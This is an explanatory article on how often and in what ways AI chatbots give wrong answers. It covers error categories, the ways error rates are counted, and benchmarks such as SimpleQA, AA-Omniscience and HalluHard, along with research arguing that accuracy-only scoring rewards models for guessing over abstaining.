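# Wrong answers from AI chatbots: where they cluster and what they show about reliability

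## What counts as a wrong answer, and how wrong answers are counted

An AI chatbot is a computer program that replies to questions and requests in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known, and Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok work in much the same way. People ask them for facts and news, and about symptoms, taxes, refunds and homework. Some of the answers are wrong, and the makers do not dispute this. OpenAI's advice page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* says that ChatGPT can give wrong dates and definitions, make up quotations and cite studies that do not exist, and that it may express high confidence in an incorrect answer.

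Published error rates for AI chatbots run from about 1% to above 80%. They vary partly because the chatbots differ, and partly because researchers made different choices about what to count as an error, whether to mark single statements or whole answers, and which questions to ask.

### Where an answer comes from

A chatbot runs on a language model trained on a very large body of text. In training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word of a sentence, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve the predictions. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a sentence that starts "Instead of turning left, she turned" and could continue with "right", "around" or "back". According to OpenAI, the model keeps no copies of the texts, only the patterns in its weights. It can therefore produce a false sentence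 that resembles a true one. Because several continuations are plausible, the model chooses among them with some randomness, so it may answer the same question differently at different times.

Training data does not include this morning's news, so many chatbots can also search the web or a document store before answering, a step called retrieval. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* describes a researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8. ChatGPT rewrites the question as a query, "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", looks at the results and sends narrower queries. Errors can enter at any step. The query may not match what the user meant, the page may be old, or the model may misreport an accurate page. OpenAI tells users that results and citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, and that they should open the cited page and check.

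A chatbot's answer also depends on the conversation so far. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares this text to a "working memory", separate from the training data, in which every message and reply accumulates. A chatbot's own mistake therefore becomes part of the material for its next answer. The software can also add saved notes from earlier conversations before the user's first message, according to Anthropic's *Parametric memory and context*. In long conversations, some chat interfaces drop the oldest messages to make room, and Anthropic says that accuracy and recall degrade as the text grows.

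### Questions that depend on earlier questions

Researchers were testing exchanges of this kind before ChatGPT existed. They called the task conversational question answering, and two datasets from 2018 shaped it. *CoQA* (Reddy, Chen and Manning, 2018) paired crowd workers who could both see a short passage. One worker in each pair asked questions and the other answered, and the dataset contains 127,000 questions from 8,000 conversations. One passage is about Jessica, who is turning 80 and expecting three relatives. After learning that she is expecting visitors, the questioner asks "How many?" and then "Who?" The last question is unclear without the earlier turns, where a turn is one user message together with the reply. In a sample of 150 questions, about 70% depended on earlier turns.

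A made-up passage shows how a correct answer can depend on earlier questions. Anna Berg opened a bakery in 1987 with her sister Clara. Clara left in 1994, and Anna left in 2010. A user asks who opened the bakery with Anna, and the answer is Clara. The user then asks "When did she leave?" The answer is 1994, because "she" is Clara. If the first question had been which sister stayed longer, "she" would be Anna and the answer would be 2010. The user's third question, "Why?", depends on both earlier turns. The passage gives no reason, so the only correct reply is that the text does not say. If a system answers that the sisters quarrelled, the answer is plausible but wrong, because nothing in the passage supports it.

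Questions without an answer are rare in CoQA, where the questioner could read the passage. *QuAC* (Choi, He and colleagues, 2018) hid the passage from the questioner. A "student" who saw little more than the heading of a Wikipedia section asked questions of a "teacher", who had the full text and replied with excerpts from it. Of the roughly 100,000 questions, 20% had no answer in the section. In one dialogue, the student learns that Daffy Duck was barely more than a bit player in his first cartoon, asks "Who was the star?", and gets the reply "No answer".

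Questions can be unanswerable for different reasons. In *A Qualitative Comparison of CoQA, SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC*, Yatskar (2018) separated questions about missing information from questions with a false premise, a mistaken assumption built into the question. The first kind includes a question about January's record high when an article on temperature extremes does not give it. The second includes "When is the correlation positive?" when the text calls the correlation strictly negative. Missing information accounted for 71% of the unanswerable questions Yatskar sampled from QuAC. None of the sampled unanswerable questions from QuAC or CoQA had a false premise, so researchers could learn little from these two conversational datasets about how a system handles a mistaken user.

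Both tests are now out of date. When CoQA came out, the best system scored 65.4 and people scored 88.8 on F1, which measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of a reference answer. In *Do not let the history haunt you*, Mandya, O'Neill and colleagues (2020) noted that the top system had passed the human score by November 2019. They also found that the test overstated how well the systems did, because it gave them the correct answers to all the earlier questions. When they made one system work from its own earlier answers, its F1 fell from 76.0 to 71.6. One technique from that period is still in use, in which software rewrites a follow-up as a question that stands alone ("When did Clara Berg leave the bakery?"). *A Survey of the State-of-the-Art in Conversational Question Answering Systems* (2025) reports that this improved results on QuAC. ChatGPT does something similar when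 it turns a message into a search query.

The larger change is that people now ask chatbots open questions with no set passage, so a marker can no longer look up the right answer in the text. Unless a chatbot searches, it answers from the model alone, as Shen, Chen and colleagues pointed out about early ChatGPT in *In ChatGPT We Trust?* (2023). The equivalent of answering "The text does not say" is abstention, in which the chatbot replies "I don't know" or declines to give a specific answer. Early ChatGPT seldom abstained when it should have. In Shen and colleagues' tests of the March 2023 version, GPT-3.5 recognised 26.6% of the unanswerable questions and guessed at most of the rest.

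### From four kinds of error to seven

*Why Does ChatGPT Fall Short in Providing Truthful Answers?* (Zheng, Huang and Chang, 2023), an early attempt to sort ChatGPT's mistakes, identified four types. It tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 200 questions from HotpotQA, a set of fairly complex questions based on Wikipedia.

A comprehension error is a misreading of the question. One clumsily worded question asked which of two dog breeds was a variant of the Rat Terrier, and GPT-3.5 treated all the breeds in the sentence as ancestors and named a different dog. A factuality error is a wrong or missing fact. For example, GPT-3.5 said the New Orleans outfall canals were three times as long as the Augusta Canal, though they are the same length. A specificity error is an answer that is too general or too narrow. Asked what profession Kōbō Abe and Agatha Christie shared, GPT-3.5 answered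 "author", while the answer key gave "playwright". An inference error is a wrong conclusion drawn from correct facts. GPT-3.5 correctly stated that the band Muse has three members and The Raconteurs four, but concluded that Muse has more.

| | Wrong answers, of 200 | Comprehension | Factuality | Specificity | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 70 | 11 | 46 | 6 | 7 |
| GPT-4 | 51 | 6 | 37 | 3 | 5 |

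By Zheng and colleagues' own counts, factuality caused two thirds of GPT-3.5's failures and close to three quarters of GPT-4's, although they write that it caused "nearly half" of the failures. Factuality errors were also the easiest to fix. When the researchers supplied the relevant evidence with each question, GPT-3.5's wrong answers fell from 70 to 14, and its factuality errors from 46 to 6. This is roughly the argument for retrieval, though a real search does not always find the right sentence.

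The four types suit short questions with one right answer each, though specificity is hard to judge even there. The answer "author" is true of both writers and counts as an error only because of what the answer key says. For longer answers, the scheme has no category for a correct statement with the wrong page cited beside it, an outdated rule, or a missing warning. Later classifications fill some of these gaps. *HAD* (2025) separates statements that contradict established knowledge from fabrications, which reliable sources can neither confirm nor refute. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study of four chatbots, lists false assumptions, fabricated references and answers that do not fit the context. In one example, a user asked about a refund for a bus journey, and the chatbot LeChat answered using flight regulations.

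Most errors in chatbots' answers to open questions fall into seven categories. The examples in the table are invented. In them, a customer asks a chatbot about the returns policy of a shop that accepts returns within 30 days, except for sale items, and charges for postage.

| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False fact | A statement is false at the time and place that the question concerns | "You have 60 days." |
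| Unsupported detail | A plausible statement has no support in the model's knowledge or its sources | "The shop extends this to 45 days at Christmas." |
| Wrong source | The cited page does not support the statement | "You have 30 days", with a link to a page about delivery times |
| Outdated answer | A statement that was once true appears as current | "You have 14 days", which was the rule until last year |
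| Accepted false premise | The answer builds on the user's mistaken assumption | The customer asks where to print the free postage label, and the answer explains how |
| Omission | The answer lacks a figure, condition or warning and misleads without it | "You have 30 days", to someone holding a sale item |
| Inconsistency | The same question gets a materially different answer when the user asks again | 30 days on Monday, 28 on Tuesday |

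False facts are also called factual errors, and unsupported details are also called hallucinations, though many writers use "hallucination" more broadly. OpenAI's advice page uses it for any response that is not factually accurate. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how researchers measure hallucination, uses it for statements without evidence, statements that contradict a given source and statements that contradict established facts. The study also shows why it helps to distinguish these. A statement can be true without support in the supplied source, or false despite having that support, because the source is wrong.

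A statement is grounded if the source cited for it supports it. Popular Science's *Why you shouldn't trust everything you find in an AI web search* reports a May 2026 study of tens of thousands of queries to Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The citations did not support 11% of the results. Many of those results may still have been true, but readers could not tell from the citations.

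Outdated answers are false facts that were once true, and they need their own category because the remedy is different. Every model's training data stops at some date. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives January 2026 as the end of that model's reliable knowledge, and Anthropic will not retire the model before June 2027. By then, its answers will be about seventeen months behind unless it searches. Its successor has knowledge up to June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, but it came out in September, so it was already more than two months behind at release.

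When a user's question contains a false premise, the chatbot's error is to accept it. One question in a legal test was how the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry. The law contains no such requirement, but Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) found in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* that many systems answered as if it did. Under the instructions in *From Passive Response to Proactive Correction* (2026), a good reply corrects the premise and then answers what the user evidently wanted to know. If a question dates David Baltimore's Nobel Prize to 1976, the reply should give the correct year, 1975, and then answer the rest of the question. If correcting the premise leaves nothing to answer, the reply needs only the correction.

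Inconsistency also has more than one meaning in the literature. *EduWild* (2026), which studies chatbots that teachers set up, uses "internal inconsistency" for a bot that contradicts something it said earlier in the same conversation. This is easy to spot in a transcript. A bot can also give different answers to the same question on different occasions. Detecting that requires asking the question again, which is why Shen and colleagues ran all their tests five times and reported the averages.

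### What sets the headline rate

Researchers who agree on all seven categories can still report very different error rates for the same chatbot. The biggest reason is often the unit they count, which can be a whole conversation, a whole answer, or a claim, meaning one separately checkable statement within an answer. Das and colleagues marked the same answers both by claim and by whole answer. One of their systems combined OpenAI's GPT-5 with a keyword search over the text of the GDPR, and its answers averaged 17.9 claims. Only 1.5% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted, but 20.1% of the answers contained at least one such claim.

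If each claim has the same chance *p* of being bad, independently of the others, then an answer with *n* claims contains at least one bad claim with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For GPT-5, with *p* = 0.015 and *n* = 17.9, this is about 24%. The observed share was a little lower, partly because bad claims tend to occur together, and half of the 30 flawed answers had more than one. The formula also implies that longer answers are more likely to be flawed at the same claim error rate. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model that Das and colleagues ran with a different search method, had a claim error rate of 4.7%, three times GPT-5's. But its answers averaged only six claims, and 21.5% of them were flawed, almost the same share as for GPT-5. GPT-5 was therefore more reliable for a user who reads a single claim, but not for one who acts on the whole answer.

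The number of claims in an answer depends partly on how the marker divides it. "Anna and Clara Berg opened the bakery in 1987" can count as one claim or as three (Anna opened it, Clara opened it, the year was 1987). If only the year is wrong, the error rate is 100% with one claim and 33% with three. Belikova and Rykov give this as one reason why scores from different tests are not comparable. Markers also need a rule for repeated errors. The marking guide in *HalluDetect* (2025), a study of legal chatbots, counts an inconsistency that recurs in a conversation only once.

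Counting wrong answers by whole conversation is the strictest method. Choi and colleagues' best system did at least as well as the average person on about 55% of QuAC's questions, but it did so on every question in only 4 to 5% of conversations.

The error rate depends on whether declined questions are counted. If a chatbot is asked 100 questions, declines 40 and answers 30 wrongly, its error rate is 30% of all questions but 50% of the questions it tried to answer. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, excludes declined questions from one of its rates. Both figures are legitimate. The first is useful to someone who wants to know how often a chatbot will give a wrong answer, and the second to someone who already has an answer and wants to know how likely it is to be wrong.

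The error rate also depends on how strictly claims are judged. Das and colleagues did a second, more lenient count that included only claims the evidence contradicted, not those it merely failed to support. For GPT-5 with keyword search, the error rate per claim fell from 1.5% to 0.9%, and the rate per answer fell from 20.1% to 10.7%. The same answers therefore give four defensible error rates, and the highest is more than twenty times the lowest.

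The number of wrong answers counted also depends on the test's format. Multiple-choice tests are easy to mark, but a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, and the format can't show whether a chatbot would add an unsupported detail or omit a warning. Free answers are closer to what people get from a chatbot but much harder to mark. The old method, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, is crude. Suppose the question is who visited Jessica, the reference answer is "Annie, Melanie and Josh", and the system replies "Annie and Josh". All three of its words match, and it has found three of the four words in the reference, so it gets an F1 score of 0.86 despite leaving out one of the three visitors.

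Somebody has to read the answers, but human markers are slow and disagree more than one might expect. Belikova and Rykov reanalysed 154 English examples in which several people had highlighted the erroneous words, and compared each person's highlighting with that of the majority of the others. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the score was 0.29 if the highlighted stretches had to match exactly and 0.65 if partial overlap earned credit.

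The alternative is a model grader, a language model that marks another model's answers. It is fast and cheap, but the error count depends largely on the rules its operators write. *AutoData* (2026) prints the instructions its researchers gave a Gemini model for marking factual errors in documents. The grader was to list only errors it was confident about, treat a false alarm as worse than a missed error, and ignore statements that were outdated but once true, unless they were clearly wrong today. These rules are sensible for cleaning up training data, which was their purpose, but applied to a chatbot's answers they would give a low error rate and leave many outdated answers uncounted. A model grader that relies on its own general knowledge can also have the same gaps as the model it is marking.

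Finally, the error rate depends on which questions are asked. *HalluScore* (2026) uses Arabic questions chosen because they tend to provoke hallucinations. Three of the models tested, including OpenAI's o3, gave factually wrong answers to more than 80% of the questions, and a Claude Sonnet model did so for about 36%. Such a set can be used to compare models, but not to predict how often a chatbot will get an ordinary question wrong. Smaller changes in the questions can matter nearly as much. Das and colleagues' system with GPT-5 and keyword search also answered questions on a French-language civil code. Its answers were flawed for 8.3% of the benchmark's own questions and 33.8% of the 71 questions that an outside legal expert had drafted by hand.

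An invented example illustrates several of these choices. A user asks how to clean mould off bathroom tiles with bleach. Seven of the reply's eight claims are true, including the main one, that diluted bleach removes the mould. The eighth, that an opened bottle keeps its strength for ten years, is false. The marking guide also requires a warning never to mix bleach with an acidic descaler, because the mixture gives off chlorine gas, but the reply doesn't include one.

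| What the marker counts | Result |
|---|---|
| False claims, as a share of all claims | 1 of 8, or 12.5% |
| False claims and missing required points together | 2 of 9, or 22.2% |
| Strict test: nothing false and nothing required missing | Fail |
| Main point only | Pass |

If all of a chatbot's answers were like this one, its error rate would be 12.5% by claims, 100% on the strict test and 0% on the main point. The claim-based rate would still be 12.5% if the answer had included the warning. The missing warning is the dangerous fault here, but a count of claims does not include it because it covers only what the answer states.

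## Short factual questions without web search: guessing instead of saying "I don't know"

A chatbot without web search should say it doesn't know when it hasn't learned the answer in training, but models often guess instead. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the DeepSeek-V3 model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

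*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions that OpenAI built to test this behaviour. Its questions include who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno) and which US station the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect* debuted on (KVOS-TV). Each question must have one undisputed answer that will not change. Question writers could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, for example, because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would be right, so they had to ask for the city or the company. A second person then answered each question independently, and the researchers kept it only if the two answers matched. After a further check of 1,000 questions, they estimated that about 3% of the set was still faulty, for instance because two reputable websites disagreed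 about a date.

For each question, the writers also looked at four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and discarded the question if all four were correct. SimpleQA is therefore hard by design and, like HalluScore, doesn't show how often chatbots are wrong in ordinary use.

A model grader marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the answer is Wout Weghorst. The grader marks "Virgil van Dijk" as incorrect, and "I don't know" or a suggestion to look it up as not attempted. If a reply names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may have scored too, the grader still marks it as incorrect. Wei and colleagues read 300 marked replies and disagreed with the grader about two.

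OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an article that accompanied Kalai and colleagues' paper, compares two of the company's smaller models on SimpleQA.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

Ranked by accuracy, o4-mini comes first, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers as the newer model. The newer model gave fewer wrong answers because it was better at abstaining when it could not answer correctly.

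### Why facts that appear once are error-prone

Kalai and colleagues' explanation has two parts, one about training and one about marking. The first concerns the base model, which has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained further to be a useful assistant.

A base model rarely misspells a word, because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one person's birthday from other people's. Kalai and colleagues show that a base model would get such facts wrong even if every sentence in its training text were true.

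Their proof compares writing statements with a simpler task, sorting them. Imagine a pile that is half true statements from the training text and half random errors. Any language model can sort the pile, after a fashion, if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that sorts badly must also write errors:

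error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of possible errors) − *δ*

The second term is small for birthdays because each person has 364 wrong dates. The last term, *δ*, measures calibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their actual share of the training text. Base training pushes *δ* towards zero because it aims to match that text. If a model has never seen a person's birthday, it can sort true dates from false ones no better than chance. Its sorting error rate is then about 50%, and doubling that gives an error rate close to 100% for such birthdays.

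The next step in the proof is to estimate how often a model will face a fact it has never seen, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions concern people whose birthday appears only once. If one mention is removed at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining text no longer contains that birthday. The share of one-off mentions is thus a good estimate of the chance that the next birthday will be new. A calibrated base model still produces a date in such cases as often as the training text would, and a random date is wrong 364 times in 365. Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

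The "about" matters in small samples. With a probability of at least 99%, the exact bound is

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

where *s* is the share of one-off facts, *E* the number of wrong answers available for each question and *N* the number of training examples. For birthdays with *s* at 20%, and leaving *δ* aside, the guaranteed minimum is about 18% with a hundred million examples and about 8% with a million. With only 1,000 examples, the formula guarantees nothing.

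The theory fits the fact that models rarely get a country's capital wrong, since capitals appear many times in the training text. It fits invented references less well. Books and papers also tend to be mentioned many times, on publishers' pages and in other people's bibliographies, yet chatbots often make up references. The journal version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), acknowledges this and suggests a different cause, that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. It also cites experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely confirm the link between errors and facts that appear only once in the training text.

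Another theoretical paper, *Innovation* (2026), points out that the earlier framework of Kalai and Vempala (2024) counts a statement as a fact only if it belongs to the body of documents that the training text comes from. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia, even a true one. Such a statement is closer to an unsupported detail than to a false fact. The objection applies less to the 2025 paper, because it starts from a set of errors and assumes that the training text contains none of them. Real training text does contain errors, which would push the error rate up.

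Even so, errors are not inevitable in a finished chatbot. A program that looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise said "I don't know" would never be wrong. It would imitate the training text poorly, but imitating that text is no longer the goal after base training.

### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

Developers use further training to reduce these errors, but Kalai and colleagues also argue that guessing survives it because of how models are tested. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Guessing therefore never lowers a model's score and may raise it, however unsure the model is. A blind guess at a birthday, for example, is worth 1/365 of a point on average. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but under its marking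 guide "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer with factual errors. Developers use such scores to choose between versions of a model, so a version that guesses has an advantage over one that abstains.

The remedy they propose is old and familiar from school exams: deduct points for wrong answers, and say so in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs *L* points. A model whose answer has probability *p* of being right can expect *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* points from giving it. To make answering pay only above a chosen level of confidence *t*, the examiner sets *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*). Answering then beats abstaining when

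*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) > 0

Multiplying by (1 − *t*) gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*. The term *pt* cancels from both sides and leaves *p* > *t*. A penalty of 1 point therefore sets the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 3 sets it at 75%, and a penalty of 9 sets it at 90%. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 75% as 2.)

OpenAI's two models look very different under these rules. The table gives points per 100 SimpleQA questions.

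| | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| A model that always abstains | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Any penalty for wrong answers above about 0.04 points puts gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead. But with a penalty of 1 point, it still scores slightly worse than a model that never answers, because only 46% of the answers it attempted were right. The comparison is a little unfair to both models, since SimpleQA's standard instructions do not mention a penalty, so neither could adjust to one.

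### Which current models guess

A newer test, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), penalises wrong answers. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. The researchers, who work for the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, used GPT-5 to draw the questions from authoritative sources, which could favour models of the same family. The tested models get no search tools and are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. An AI model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

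The test's main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1. It also has a "hallucination rate":

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

This hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all replies that were not correct. GPT-5's rate was 81% in November 2025. It answered 39% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 81% of the remaining 61%, or about 49% of all questions. By the same formula, o4-mini's rate on SimpleQA is 75 out of 76, or about 99%, and gpt-5-thinking-mini's is 26 out of 78, or 33%. OpenAI's article uses "hallucinations" for the share of all questions answered wrongly, 75% and 26%, so the same test results can be reported as quite different hallucination rates.

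The latest results, from early December 2026, are in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest effort setting, has both the best accuracy, 79%, and the best net score, 67. The 12-point difference means that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. That is about 57% of the questions it did not get right, so when Fable 5.2 lacks the answer, it gives a wrong one more often than not. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each, because they nearly always abstain or give a partial answer instead. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third with 8%, so a low rate is not a sign of wide knowledge. OpenAI's article makes the same point with the example of a small model that knows no Māori and can easily say so, while a model that knows some has to judge how far its knowledge goes.

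The same subtraction works for earlier results. Artificial Analysis published the figures for GPT-5.5 around April 2026, and its *AA-Omniscience* listed those for Claude Fable 5.1 around September. The last two columns below are approximate, calculated from the published accuracy and net score.

| Model | Right | Net score | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 20 | 37% | 86% |
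| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 33 | 22% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 43 | 24% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (newer question set) | 79% | 67 | 12% | 57% |

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. This lowered most models' scores, so the last row is not strictly comparable with the others.

Results by subject are harder to use. In November 2025, Jackson and colleagues found that no model was the most reliable in every subject. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences, GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. All of these models now have successors. Artificial Analysis also scales the scores separately within each subject, so they can show which model is best at law but not whether models guess more about law than about health.

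### What abstaining costs, and whether marking changes models

A model that abstains more also withholds some answers that would have been right. It withholds fewer of these if it distinguishes doubtful answers from reliable ones well. Wei and colleagues found that models have some ability to do this. When a model answered the same question 100 times, the answers it gave most often were more likely to be right. But the confidence percentages that models stated were consistently too high.

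In a 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues measured the downside of guessing by running GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA twice. One run used the standard question, and the other added an instruction telling the model to make its best guess because only correct answers would earn credit.

| GPT-5-mini | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| Told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

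Guessing added 5.8 right answers and 55.9 wrong ones per 100 questions, or nearly ten wrong answers for each right one. A user of the standard version loses very little when it doesn't answer.

Cruder methods have greater drawbacks. In February 2026 the same researchers had four larger models answer every SimpleQA question twice. A model abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the paper's published scores.

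| | Right, before and after | Wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The method removed roughly two to four wrong answers for each right answer lost. For Gemini 3 Pro, which had the worst ratio, it is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. That is plausible for most uses, but the harm varies widely. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented expansion of an acronym with a made-up figure for how many people a lift can carry. All four models would have dropped on a leaderboard that counts only accuracy.

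A model can also improve without giving up many correct answers. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that the model had a net score of 13 on AA-Omniscience at launch. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 33, although Artificial Analysis put their accuracy at 56% and 55% respectively. Nearly all of the gain must have come from fewer wrong answers, which fell from around 40% of questions to about 22%.

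It is less clear that a change in marking would change the models that companies release. When Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring in each question, the four models abstained more as the stakes rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better to leave every question blank. The experiment changed only the instructions and how the models produced answers, not their training, so it cannot show what developers would do if the leaderboards changed.

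*Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that version 4.0 of Artificial Analysis's headline index, a prominent leaderboard, dropped MMLU-Pro, which counts only accuracy, and added AA-Omniscience. AA-Omniscience is still among the nine tests in version 5.0.1. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a widely read annual survey, now lists it too, under factuality.

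The evidence that this has changed models is mixed. Gemini's improvement fits the argument. But gpt-5-thinking-mini was already declining to answer half of SimpleQA before AA-Omniscience existed, when accuracy-only tests dominated, so OpenAI evidently had other reasons to discourage guessing. GPT-5.5, which came out after the index had changed, had a hallucination rate of about 86%, slightly above GPT-5's. With a penalty of 1, a model can also make up for wrong guesses by knowing more, as Claude Fable 5.2's first place shows. Scoring is probably one of several causes of guessing, and the stronger claim that better scoreboards would largely fix the problem remains untested.

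Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that people who use chatbots almost never say how confident an answer should be. In ordinary use, even a model that follows a stated threshold perfectly has to work out whether a mistake would be harmless, as in a pub quiz, or dangerous, as in work on a lift. Besides answering or abstaining, a chatbot can say that it is unsure, leave out the doubtful detail or ask what the user means, but SimpleQA gives little credit for such replies.

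### What search changes

Search largely solves SimpleQA. The question writers had to supply a web page that supported each answer, and Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions, so a chatbot with search only needs to find the page and read it correctly. According to OpenAI's article, some models reach nearly 100% on the test. The 75% error rate of o4-mini is for a model without web access, and a chatbot that can search should have a much lower one.

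Guessing still matters when a chatbot can search the web. Some searches find nothing useful, and scoring that counts only correct answers still rewards a guess in those cases. A chatbot that decides when to search also has to detect gaps in its knowledge, and Jackson and colleagues warn that overconfident models may skip a search they need. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. None searched the web, and each gave a different wrong title and a wrong year.

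## Conversations of several turns: unsupported details and repeated mistakes

Each SimpleQA question has one short fact as its answer. Many people want an explanation from a chatbot instead, and then ask about part of it. An explanation can easily contain a dozen claims, and the chatbot's next answer builds on them.

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, tested chatbots in conversations of several turns, and the test's website gives an example. A user who has heard that language models "hallucinate" asks what that means, then asks for a simple way to test for it. The chatbot recommends SimpleQA, correctly cites the 2024 paper that introduced it, and says that its questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". But SimpleQA includes only questions whose answers do not change, so the cited paper contradicts that detail. A user who looked up the citation and found the right title would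 probably not read far enough to notice the error.

### How HalluHard produces and marks a conversation

The test has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, academic research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Most of the legal questions come from an earlier study of legal research tools. In one, a mechanic is on trial for assaulting a nurse. A witness would testify that, the night before the alleged assault, the mechanic said he was going to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. The chatbot has to say whether the testimony is admissible.

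OpenAI's GPT-5-mini wrote the research questions from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023. Half of the papers had more than 1,000 citations and half had only 5 to 30. It wrote the medical questions from published guidelines, such as those of NICE, which issues guidance for the health service in England. One medical question asks for a discussion of how protein kinase inhibitors work against cancer, with examples of their targets. Few patients would phrase a question that way, and the medical part of the test is more like a written exam.

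After each of the chatbot's first two answers, another language model plays the user. It reads the conversation so far and writes a natural, specific follow-up question, so each conversation has three turns. Every question includes an instruction to cite a source in the text for each factual claim. A chatbot without search has to cite sources from memory.

The marking of the law, research and medical answers has several steps:

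1. A language model picks out the claims that have a citation attached, and the researchers sample five from each answer.
2. A model grader searches the web for evidence on each claim. It looks at five results at a time and stops when it has enough, or after five rounds.
3. It opens the most promising pages, including PDFs, and selects up to about 1,500 words of relevant text.
4. It decides whether the source exists exactly as cited, and whether the source fully supports the claim. If either answer is no, the claim is a hallucination.

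A statement such as "I would need to check the case" counts as an abstention and not as an error.

HalluHard's grader improves on SAFE, an older and widely used grader, mainly by opening the full source. SAFE reads only the snippets on a page of search results. In one case, a chatbot cited a review of leptoquarks, a hypothetical type of particle, for a statement about a rare particle decay. SAFE found nothing about the decay in the snippets and marked the claim as unsupported, while HalluHard's grader opened the review and found the relevant passage.

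Programming answers seldom cite sources, so the grader reads each one in full. The grader fails an answer that tells the user to install a package that does not exist, imports a package or function that does not exist, or calls a function in a way that the software does not allow.

To check the grader, two postgraduate students marked ten research answers by hand. The answers contained just over 120 claims, and marking them took about ten hours because the students had to read the cited papers.

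| Agreement | On references | On content |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two students | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's grader with the students' joint verdicts | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| SAFE with the students' joint verdicts | 94.0% | 81.8% |

Ten answers from one field are a small basis for judging a test that covers four. In law, one person also reviewed 100 of the grader's verdicts and agreed with 94% of those on references and 86% of those on content. That reviewer knew the grader's decisions, which tends to raise agreement.

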